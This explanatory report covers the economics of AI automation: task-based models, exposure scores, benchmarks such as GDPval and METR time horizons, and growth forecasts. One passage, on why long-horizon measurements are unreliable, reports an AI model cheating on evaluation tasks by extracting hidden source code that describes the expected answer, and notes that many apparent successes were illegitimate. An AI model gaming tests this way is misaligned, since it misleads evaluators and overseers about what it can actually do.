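| Machine answers every call, employee translates | 12 | 2 |
| Employee answers 6 calls, machine answers 6 and then translates | 12 | 30 |

The machine is 30 times as fast as the employee at translation but only twice as fast at answering calls. In the time each needs to answer one call, the machine could translate five pages and the employee only a third of a page. The employee therefore has a comparative advantage in answering calls, despite being slower at it. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

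Comparative advantage guarantees the employee a useful task only as long as machine time is scarce, and it doesn't guarantee a wage the employee could live on. Answering six calls an hour saves half an hour of machine time, so the office won't pay more per hour than that half hour costs. If machine time costs $40 an hour, the employee can earn at most $20 an hour. If it falls to $1, the limit falls to 50 cents.

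Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that wages could rise or fall once machines can do all work. If people and machines are good at even slightly different things, having many more machines can make human work more valuable. But investors might also put their capital into robots instead of tools for workers, which would make the workers less productive.

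In one example, some goods need only robots and others need people with equipment. If a third of the income from the second group goes to the owners of the equipment, wages rise only when technology that makes workers more productive improves more than half as fast as the robots do. That would be hard to achieve if robots were improving as fast as AI has recently.

The economist Daniel Susskind calls the gradual spread of machines into human work "task encroachment". He thinks it is unpredictable but relentless, and that attempts to identify abilities machines will never match have failed. But he describes three limits that could leave work for people after machines outperform them at everything.

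He calls comparative advantage the "general equilibrium" limit. He accepts that it may not support a living wage, and in some of his models wages fall to zero as people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks.

The "preference" limit comes from customers who care how something is made or who does it. Chess is the best example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a person probably adds nothing to a team with a computer. Human chess is still extremely popular because spectators want to watch people play. Someone who is dying might also want company from a person who can feel sympathy. But tastes can change, and a patient who prefers a human doctor might stop caring if a machine's diagnoses were far more accurate. A popular activity also doesn't necessarily employ many people. There are few professional chess players, for example.

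The "moral" limit applies where people believe that a human ought to make a decision, such as how long to send someone to prison. Susskind argues that this limit is secure only if the reason for it has nothing to do with results. People who want human judges because they expect fairer sentences would lose that reason if a machine were fairer, but better machines would make no difference to people who think it is wrong for a machine to judge a person at all.

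### How tasks combine

The value of automating a task also depends on how easily more of it can make up for less of another. Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (a<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + a<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + …)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, each x is the amount of one task that gets done, and each a is that task's weight. Output is a kind of weighted average of the tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, determines how much a shortage of one task lowers that average. If one task becomes 1% more expensive compared with another, firms use about σ% less of it relative to the other.

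The table shows what happens when machines increase the amount of the first of two tasks and the amount of the second stays the same. The tasks have equal weights, and both amounts start at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if the first task rises 100-fold | Output if the first task rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | no ceiling |
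| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the amount of the second task sets a maximum for output, however much of the first is done.

Modellers choose different values for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Autor and colleagues set the elasticity between routine and non-routine tasks to 1 to keep the mathematics simple. Nakamura and Zeira need a value above 1, since otherwise firms in their model wouldn't adopt every new task. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labour is no higher than 1 today. The elasticity between tasks may differ from this, because machines can replace people within a task even when the tasks themselves are complements.

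In the table, nobody moves from one task to the other. In practice, a person who finishes one task sooner can spend the saved time on the rest. Suppose a report takes ten hours to write, and AI speeds up nine hours of that work by a factor of 100. Those nine hours shrink to 5.4 minutes, but the remaining hour does not change. The report now takes 65.4 minutes, so the writer produces reports about 9.2 times as fast.

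In general, if every product needs the tasks in fixed proportions and a share s of the working time is sped up k times, the whole speeds up by

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.9 and k = 100, this is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. The result never exceeds 10, however large k becomes, because a tenth of the work still takes as long as before. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law, and Thorstad's bottleneck objection to an intelligence explosion relies on the same arithmetic.

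Once machines are fast, automating another task usually helps much more than speeding up the tasks they already do. If machines do a share s = 0.9 of the work, making them 1,000 times faster than people instead of 100 (raising k from 100 to 1,000) increases the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Keeping k at 100 and raising s to 0.99 increases it to about 50. A modest new ability can therefore have a much larger effect than a big improvement in what an AI system already does well.

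### What lists of tasks leave out

Many economists now object that a job is more than a list of tasks. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, whose most visible task is reading scans. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. Radiology is now one of the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at a record rate, according to a talk summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that employers pay for jobs rather than tasks, so the effect of AI depends partly on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job.

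The order of the tasks matters too. Suppose that AI is good at the first and last steps of a process, and a person is better at the middle one. If the person does the middle step in 5 minutes and checks each of the AI's steps for 10 minutes, the process takes 25 minutes of human time. If AI does all three steps, the person spends only 15 minutes checking the final result. The firm saves time by giving AI a step that the person does better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models such chains and finds signs of the same logic in how firms already use AI.

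In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. When a machine takes over one task, workers can spend more time on the others and do them better. For example, suppose a worker divides the day equally among four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the value of the product is the four qualities multiplied together. If machines take over two tasks at the old quality, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other two, and the product becomes four times as valuable. Automating a third task at the old quality would then add nothing, because the quality of that task would halve while the quality of the worker's one remaining task doubled.

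The example shows that the value of automating a task depends on what happens to the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that firms may automate several tasks at once even if machines improve smoothly. Exposure scores add up the share of automatable tasks, so they would overstate job losses in such cases.

Economists can meet these objections to treating tasks as independent while keeping tasks as the unit of analysis, but they need more information. Government lists of what each occupation involves don't show who checks whose work or which tasks one person has to do together. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) suggests that job advertisements and studies of workflows could begin to provide this information.

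Two jobs can have the same share of their tasks automated and still change in opposite ways, depending on which tasks remain. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over similar routine work in both jobs, but wages rose for accounting clerks, who kept the work that needed the most expertise, and fell for inventory clerks, who lost it.

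EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* makes the same criticism of anyone who treats a job as a checklist and crosses out the automated tasks. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on fixed job descriptions, but less so for the models. Almost half of the effect that Autor and colleagues estimated in 2003 came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models workers with different skills who choose new occupations as tasks change, and finds large effects on earnings that vary greatly between workers.

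Automation can also change which tasks make up a job. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a machine can split a job in two if it works through a standard interface, or broaden the job if its operator needs to understand the whole case. A senior worker may keep a secure job while the junior who used to do the automated task loses theirs. For example, a law firm might still need its partners but hire fewer trainees to search through documents.

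A more basic objection is that these models usually take machine ability as given. Autor and colleagues assume that computing gets cheaper for reasons outside their model, and Zeira's firms wait for someone to invent each machine. Such models can show the effects of an invention but not predict when it will arrive. This is a large omission if AI is about to speed up its own development.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) partly answers the objection by assuming that machines get better at a task as they accumulate data on it, so the cut-off moves without any invention from outside. Automation keeps spreading if tasks are complements. If they are good substitutes, capital may flow to the tasks that already have the most data. This could in principle confine automation to a few tasks, though diminishing returns to data work against it.

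Automation can spread even if machines don't improve. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines able to do all work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. A machine that costs $1 million a year and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 would become worth buying after about 150 years of 2% annual wage growth. Better machines could make this happen much sooner, so a useful forecast needs evidence about what machines can do now and how fast they are improving.

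## Forecasting which tasks machines can do

Economists who use task-based models need estimates of what machines can do. The cheapest way to get them is to ask people, or AI models, which tasks a machine could do. Giving AI systems real work and having professionals mark the results costs more. METR's time horizon combines automatic marking with records of how long each task takes a skilled person.

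### Judging tasks from their descriptions

In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the best-known forecast of this kind. With a group of machine learning experts, they read descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one by whether computers could do the whole job. They trained a statistical model on these labels and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do this work within a decade or two, but they didn't predict how many jobs would disappear.

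Frey and Osborne's method assumes that everyone with the same job title does the same work. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used a survey in which workers in 21 OECD countries described their own tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only about a quarter of those clerks worked without teamwork or face-to-face contact. When Arntz and her colleagues estimated risk from each worker's tasks, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9%. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so the fivefold drop comes mostly from rating individual jobs instead of whole occupations.

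The 47% figure was a poor forecast of what would happen, since machines have taken over far less than that share of American jobs, although Frey and Osborne can fairly reply that they were estimating what machines would be able to do. Their ranking of occupations is harder to defend. They treated creativity as an obstacle to automation, so they gave writers about a 4% chance of being automatable and waiters 94%. Language models have since learned to write passable prose, while waiting tables is still done mostly by people.

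The scores researchers use most today come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. As *AI Exposure Scores* explains, a task counts as "exposed" if a tool based on a language model would at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering the quality. Human judges and a language model applied this test to the US government's list of what each occupation involves. About 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. An exposed task isn't necessarily automatable, because a tool could halve the time a lawyer takes to draft a contract and still need the lawyer to draft it.

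These scores depend heavily on the judge. Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with three newer models as judges, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The models agreed much more about purely physical or purely verbal work, where forecasts are least needed, and disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

Another way to check exposure scores is to compare them with what later happens to workers. Frank and colleagues found that scores from a decade of research correlated only weakly with each other, and sometimes negatively. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five explained about 30% of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations. Exposure scores are therefore somewhat useful for deciding which workers to watch, but they contain no information about timing, because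 each score records what judges thought at one moment.

### Testing AI on real work

*GDPval*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), tested AI systems directly on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into tasks, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. Other experts then compared the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality, and their scores had been rising roughly linearly.

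Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported a very different result the same month in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected complete projects from freelancers, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, and asked whether a reasonable client would accept what an AI agent produced. At publication, the agents did acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects.

The results differ mainly because the tests count different things as one task. A GDPval task is mostly a single piece of work with clear instructions, and a model does well if experts prefer its version about as often as the professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, one missing or unusable file can make a whole project fail. If a project has ten parts and an AI has an independent 70% chance of doing each part acceptably, it will finish the whole project acceptably only 2.8% of the time. The same system could therefore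 look nearly expert on one test and nearly useless on the other, with both results being accurate. The choice of fields also contributes to the difference, since many freelance projects involve video or three-dimensional design, which is harder for language models than producing documents.

Both results are more than a year old and don't describe the best current models. OpenAI now uses an internal successor called GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous Astra model. This gain is hard to interpret without the previous model's score.

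The same release includes a more informative result about reliability. On a separate test of analysing spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, this would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt. The 62.5% figure would matter more to an employer who needs the right answer every time.

Models have done worse on other recent tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its general index of AI capability. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on demanding work in areas such as chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%.

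Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models are especially valuable. Choosing tasks from those fields is a sensible way to track the best models. But models will score low on a benchmark designed to be hard for as long as it is useful, so the 12% score isn't an estimate of how much work AI can do. Estimating that would require a representative sample of tasks, including easy ones.

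### How METR measures time horizons

METR uses more than a hundred software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with solutions that a computer can check. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

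ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b ln T

Here p is the AI's chance of success, T is how long the task takes a person, and ln is the natural logarithm. The numbers a and b fit the formula to that AI's results. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so 80% success means odds of four to one. The time horizon at 50% success is the task length at which the odds are even.

For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the curve gives 50% success at 17.4 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours, so making a task 5.6 times as long divides the odds of success by four. If the curve held at its far ends, the model would succeed 20% of the time on tasks of about 98 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks. The calculation shows why a 50% horizon of two working days doesn't mean people can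 safely leave a model alone with two days' work.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can keep working, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

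Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the following values from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
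| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The ranking of models depends on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is almost twice Gemini's at a 50% success rate but shorter at 80%. The confidence intervals are too wide for either comparison to mean much. David Rein of METR wrote, according to Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

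In this table, the 80% horizon is about four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR finds that both grow at similar rates, so the gap is not closing. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days, as in METR's current fit, a model will complete with 80% success the tasks that today's best model completes with 50% success in roughly 8 to 14 months. Requiring the higher reliability would delay automation of these tasks by that long.

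### How fast the horizon is growing

Forecasters who agree about the current horizon can still disagree widely about the near future because they use different doubling times. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months, using models released since 2019. The post *metr time horizons now 10x year* argues that growth has sped up to about tenfold a year, but expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. The table shows how a 16-hour horizon would grow under several doubling times.

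| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 170 working hours |
| Models since 2023, METR's old tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 340 working hours |
| Models since 2023, METR's current fit | 129 days | 7.1-fold | 810 working hours |
| Tenfold growth a year | 110 days | 10-fold | 1,600 working hours |

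These range from about a month of full-time work to most of a year.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set and testing software in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for the same models. On the new tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

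Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found another problem with METR's curve, which assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range in 2024, so the growth in their time horizons that year overstates how much they improved. Their later growth is more impressive, because it happened in a range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

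### Why the longest measurements are unreliable

In May 2026, METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long. To place the 50% point accurately, METR needs many tasks that the model fails as well as many that it can do. With so few long tasks, a lucky success or a broken task can move the estimate by many hours.

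Cheating makes a model's time horizon harder to estimate. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. In earlier results, reviewers had also judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

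Even an accurate horizon would apply only to work that resembles METR's tasks. METR gives people and AI systems self-contained instructions, so its timings are closer to a new freelancer's than to those of an employee who knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in METR's original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that take people at least a minute. Those models are now old, but the difference between tidy and messy work remains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI.

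METR has since tested models on much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress on some abilities was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when the researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

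Progress is fastest on problems with checkable answers, probably because training uses them heavily. METR's original tasks were also checkable, so the original time horizon may be a good measure of progress on that kind of work. A forecaster who applies it to tasks that require judgement will be too optimistic unless skill at checkable work carries over.

### Sudden waves or a rising tide

Workers could experience automation as sudden even if AI improves at a steady pace. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a mistake in any one of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, an improvement that would hardly be noticeable on a one-step task, it completes the 20-step task 82% of the time.

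In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether automation works like this. The MIT researchers used more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's list of occupational tasks, leaving out those where a language model seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of the time they take. They had 41 models attempt examples of the tasks and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. A response passed if a manager would accept it without edits.

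Of all responses, 60% passed, but only 27% were better than an average worker's. Task length made little difference. Starting from a 60% success rate, making a task ten times as long lowered the rate by less than 7 percentage points. The same calculation with the slope from METR's original data gives a fall of about 26 points. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, a pattern Mertens and colleagues call a rising tide.

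The improvement was still fairly fast. The best models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, they would succeed on 88% to 97% of tasks by 2030, depending on how long the tasks take. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because growth in compute may slow.

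The same progress can be expressed as a time horizon, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate. This horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data, largely because success falls more slowly with task length in the MIT data. There, making a task twice as long lowers success by only about two percentage points, so a two-point improvement is enough to double the horizon. On METR's steeper curve, doubling the horizon takes about eight points. If length made no difference at all, a tiny improvement would make the horizon infinite. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate, which rose by about 8 to 10 points a year.

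Mertens and colleagues suggest that the two curves differ because METR's tasks have more definite answers. Subject matter can't fully explain the difference, since the MIT curve for computing and mathematical jobs is nearly as flat as the average. Large errors in reported task lengths could flatten the MIT curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.

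The format of the test seems a more likely cause. The researchers put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. That format suits an email, but a project that takes a person 20 hours usually involves finding information, opening files and recovering from mistakes. An AI can write a good short answer about such a project without doing it. The study is therefore good evidence of a rising tide in written answers, but much weaker evidence that long projects will become automatable gradually. A sudden wave becomes more likely the more an employer needs every step to be right.

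### Ability, cost and actual use

Even a perfect measure of what machines can do wouldn't tell an employer which tasks are worth giving them. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, an AI succeeds half the time, and someone has to check its work. If checking takes an hour and the person redoes every failure, the average time is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours. At 80% success, it is 1.8 hours. But if checking takes three hours, using the AI wastes an hour at 50% success and saves only 12 minutes at 80%. Leaving aside the price of the AI, it saves time only when

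success rate × time the task takes a person > time needed for checking

Software does unusually well on this test because programs can check much of the work with little effort. Carefully checking a legal opinion might take nearly as long as writing it. A single time horizon therefore can't show when automation becomes worthwhile across the economy, even if AI systems are equally capable in every field. Mertens and colleagues point out that businesses also have to connect AI to their own files and comply with regulations. These costs may keep smaller firms from using it.

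Researchers have to look at use to find out which tasks AI actually does. Anthropic's Economic Index matches anonymised conversations with its Claude models to the US government's list of work tasks. In the first edition, from early 2025, computing and mathematical work accounted for 37% of conversations, though only about 3% of American workers had such jobs. Exposure scores had correctly rated this work as highly exposed, but they had also rated much office work that way, and people used Claude far less for it. The scores were therefore a poor guide to how quickly use would spread.

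Usage data have their own limits. A conversation shows that someone asked for help with a task, but not that the answer was useful. Programmers may also prefer Claude, while office workers use a rival product or the AI built into their email. And usage data describe the present, so a forecast still needs a measure of how fast AI is improving.

METR's series is the best available measure for forecasting which tasks machines can do, provided forecasters apply it to long, checkable software tasks and treat the doubling time as uncertain by a factor of about two. It is much worse for forecasting employment. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that some chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, although METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. In AI research, the delay between AI being able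 to do a task and being used for it should be much shorter, since AI companies are the first to use their own new systems. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded without help on only 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, twice the rate seven months earlier.

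## From automated tasks to economic growth

Some economists using task-based models have forecast that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while others have forecast that it could make incomes infinite by about 2060. They mostly agree about how the models work. Their forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about how many tasks machines can't do, how much those tasks limit the rest of the economy, and whether machines will eventually do them all.

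### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast, in Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), is for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The forecast relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. For small changes, the rise in productivity equals the percentage cost saving in an activity multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If road haulage made up 5% of the economy and became 10% cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by 0.5%.

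Acemoglu's first draft, from April 2024, multiplied four numbers:

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | The exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues |
| Share of exposed work that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Experiments with writers and customer support staff |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | Industry data |

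The first two give 4.6% of all work, and the last two give a cost saving of about 15%. Multiplying the results gives 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stresses that this is the gain for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu lowered the decade estimate to 0.66% in the published paper. He also argued that the experiments covered fairly easy tasks with clear measures of success. Allowing for harder tasks brought the draft's estimate below 0.55%, and Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (June 2026) still gave roughly that figure.

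Later systems have made at least two of these inputs out of date. The 27% saving comes from people using early chatbots and writing aids, which couldn't work through a task for hours as current agents can. The exposure scores reflect what judges in 2023 thought language models could help with. The 23% is also out of date, because firms usually had to adapt a computer vision system to each use, whereas one general model can serve thousands of firms.

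Acemoglu's method gives a much higher estimate with newer inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses this method but estimates that 42% of jobs are potentially exposed, meaning that AI could automate at least half of the work they involve. If 42% of work is exposed, firms can profitably automate half of it, and doing so saves half the labour cost, Acemoglu's multiplication gives 6% over ten years instead of 0.7%.

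Other economists have reached similar numbers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure. Anthropic applied the same framework to data on how people use Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude, but the low end of its range matches Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

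No plausible inputs would make Acemoglu's method predict an explosion. Even if machines did all the exposed work for free, productivity would rise by only 20% × 57%, or about 11%. The method estimates savings on a fixed list of tasks and leaves out anything AI might invent. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the paper's biggest problem, since Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside channels such as research. The criticism is fair when someone uses 0.66% as an upper limit on what AI can do, but the figure is much more reasonable as an estimate of savings from the chatbots of 2023.

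### Weak links

In 2017, Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled what would happen if automation kept spreading, and found that the outcome depends on whether it ever reaches every task. Tasks in their model are complements, so as automated work gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Similarly, machines made food much cheaper, and as food became a smaller part of household budgets, further progress in farming added less to economic growth.

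If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady even though machines end up doing almost everything. Each newly automated task raises the machines' share of income, while falling prices for tasks automated earlier lower it. But if machines can do every task in producing both goods and ideas, there may be nothing left to limit growth, and it can become explosive.

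Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold growth down "weak links". American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines and computers didn't permanently raise that rate, though it might have fallen without them. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. A computer can solve equations almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which equations are worth solving. According to Jones, information technology has accounted for only about 3% to 4.5% of the economy's value added since the 1980s, because its prices fell so quickly.

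Jones and Tonetti work out how much weak links matter in an extreme case. Suppose machines could do some of the economy's work in unlimited amounts. GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, would then be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

where s is the share of GDP that currently pays for this work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Work that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
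|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The same formula therefore gives both tiny and enormous gains. At σ = 1, where no task is essential, even the gain in the software row becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) highlights the resulting 19% gain from automating all cognitive work, which it says would take decades to arrive. But any estimate of σ has to come from past automation, and AI may be better than earlier machines at finding ways around a scarce task.

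The 19% figure also assumes that the accountants and programmers whom machines replace add nothing anywhere else, because the formula keeps the amount of all other work fixed. If they moved into the remaining jobs and raised output there by a quarter, GDP would rise by nearly 50%. Some of them would need years of retraining, but it is hard to believe that none would find other work over several decades.

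Jones thinks AI could be dangerous even if growth is slow. Weak links delay the benefits because nearly all of them must be removed before growth takes off, but breaking one link can be enough to do great harm. For example, an AI superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system. In his February 2026 slides, Jones notes that if people value avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person, large spending on AI safety is easy to justify. He suggests about $100 billion for the United States, a third of 1% of its GDP.

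### When growth becomes explosive

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. By their calculations, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. So most of the gain came from moving more tasks to machines. The evidence is weaker than the precise figure suggests, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated each year, a method they call "heroic".

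They then simulate the future in two ways, one assuming that machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, and the other that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The numbers come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026.

| | Like business generally | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
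| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback from ideas to more ideas | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long-run result | 19% growth a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

The feedback number plays the same role as the returns to research in models of an intelligence explosion, and the threshold for an explosion is also 1. In the slower version, the number is just below 1. Growth still rises toward 19% a year, but so gradually that incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the current trend. In the faster version, the explosion takes about four decades despite the strong feedback, because people still do some essential tasks until then. If 3% of tasks always need people, the explosion never happens, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

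Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to this assumption about weak links. The timing of automation matters too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has 13% growth by 2040, higher than in the March draft. But the blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks machines will take over the remaining tasks much earlier.

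Explosive growth may not require AI to do research. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating the production of goods would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. If robots replaced those that wore out and also increased their number by 25% each year, output would double about every three years without new inventions. Automating only research has a less certain effect, since people would still have to make the goods.

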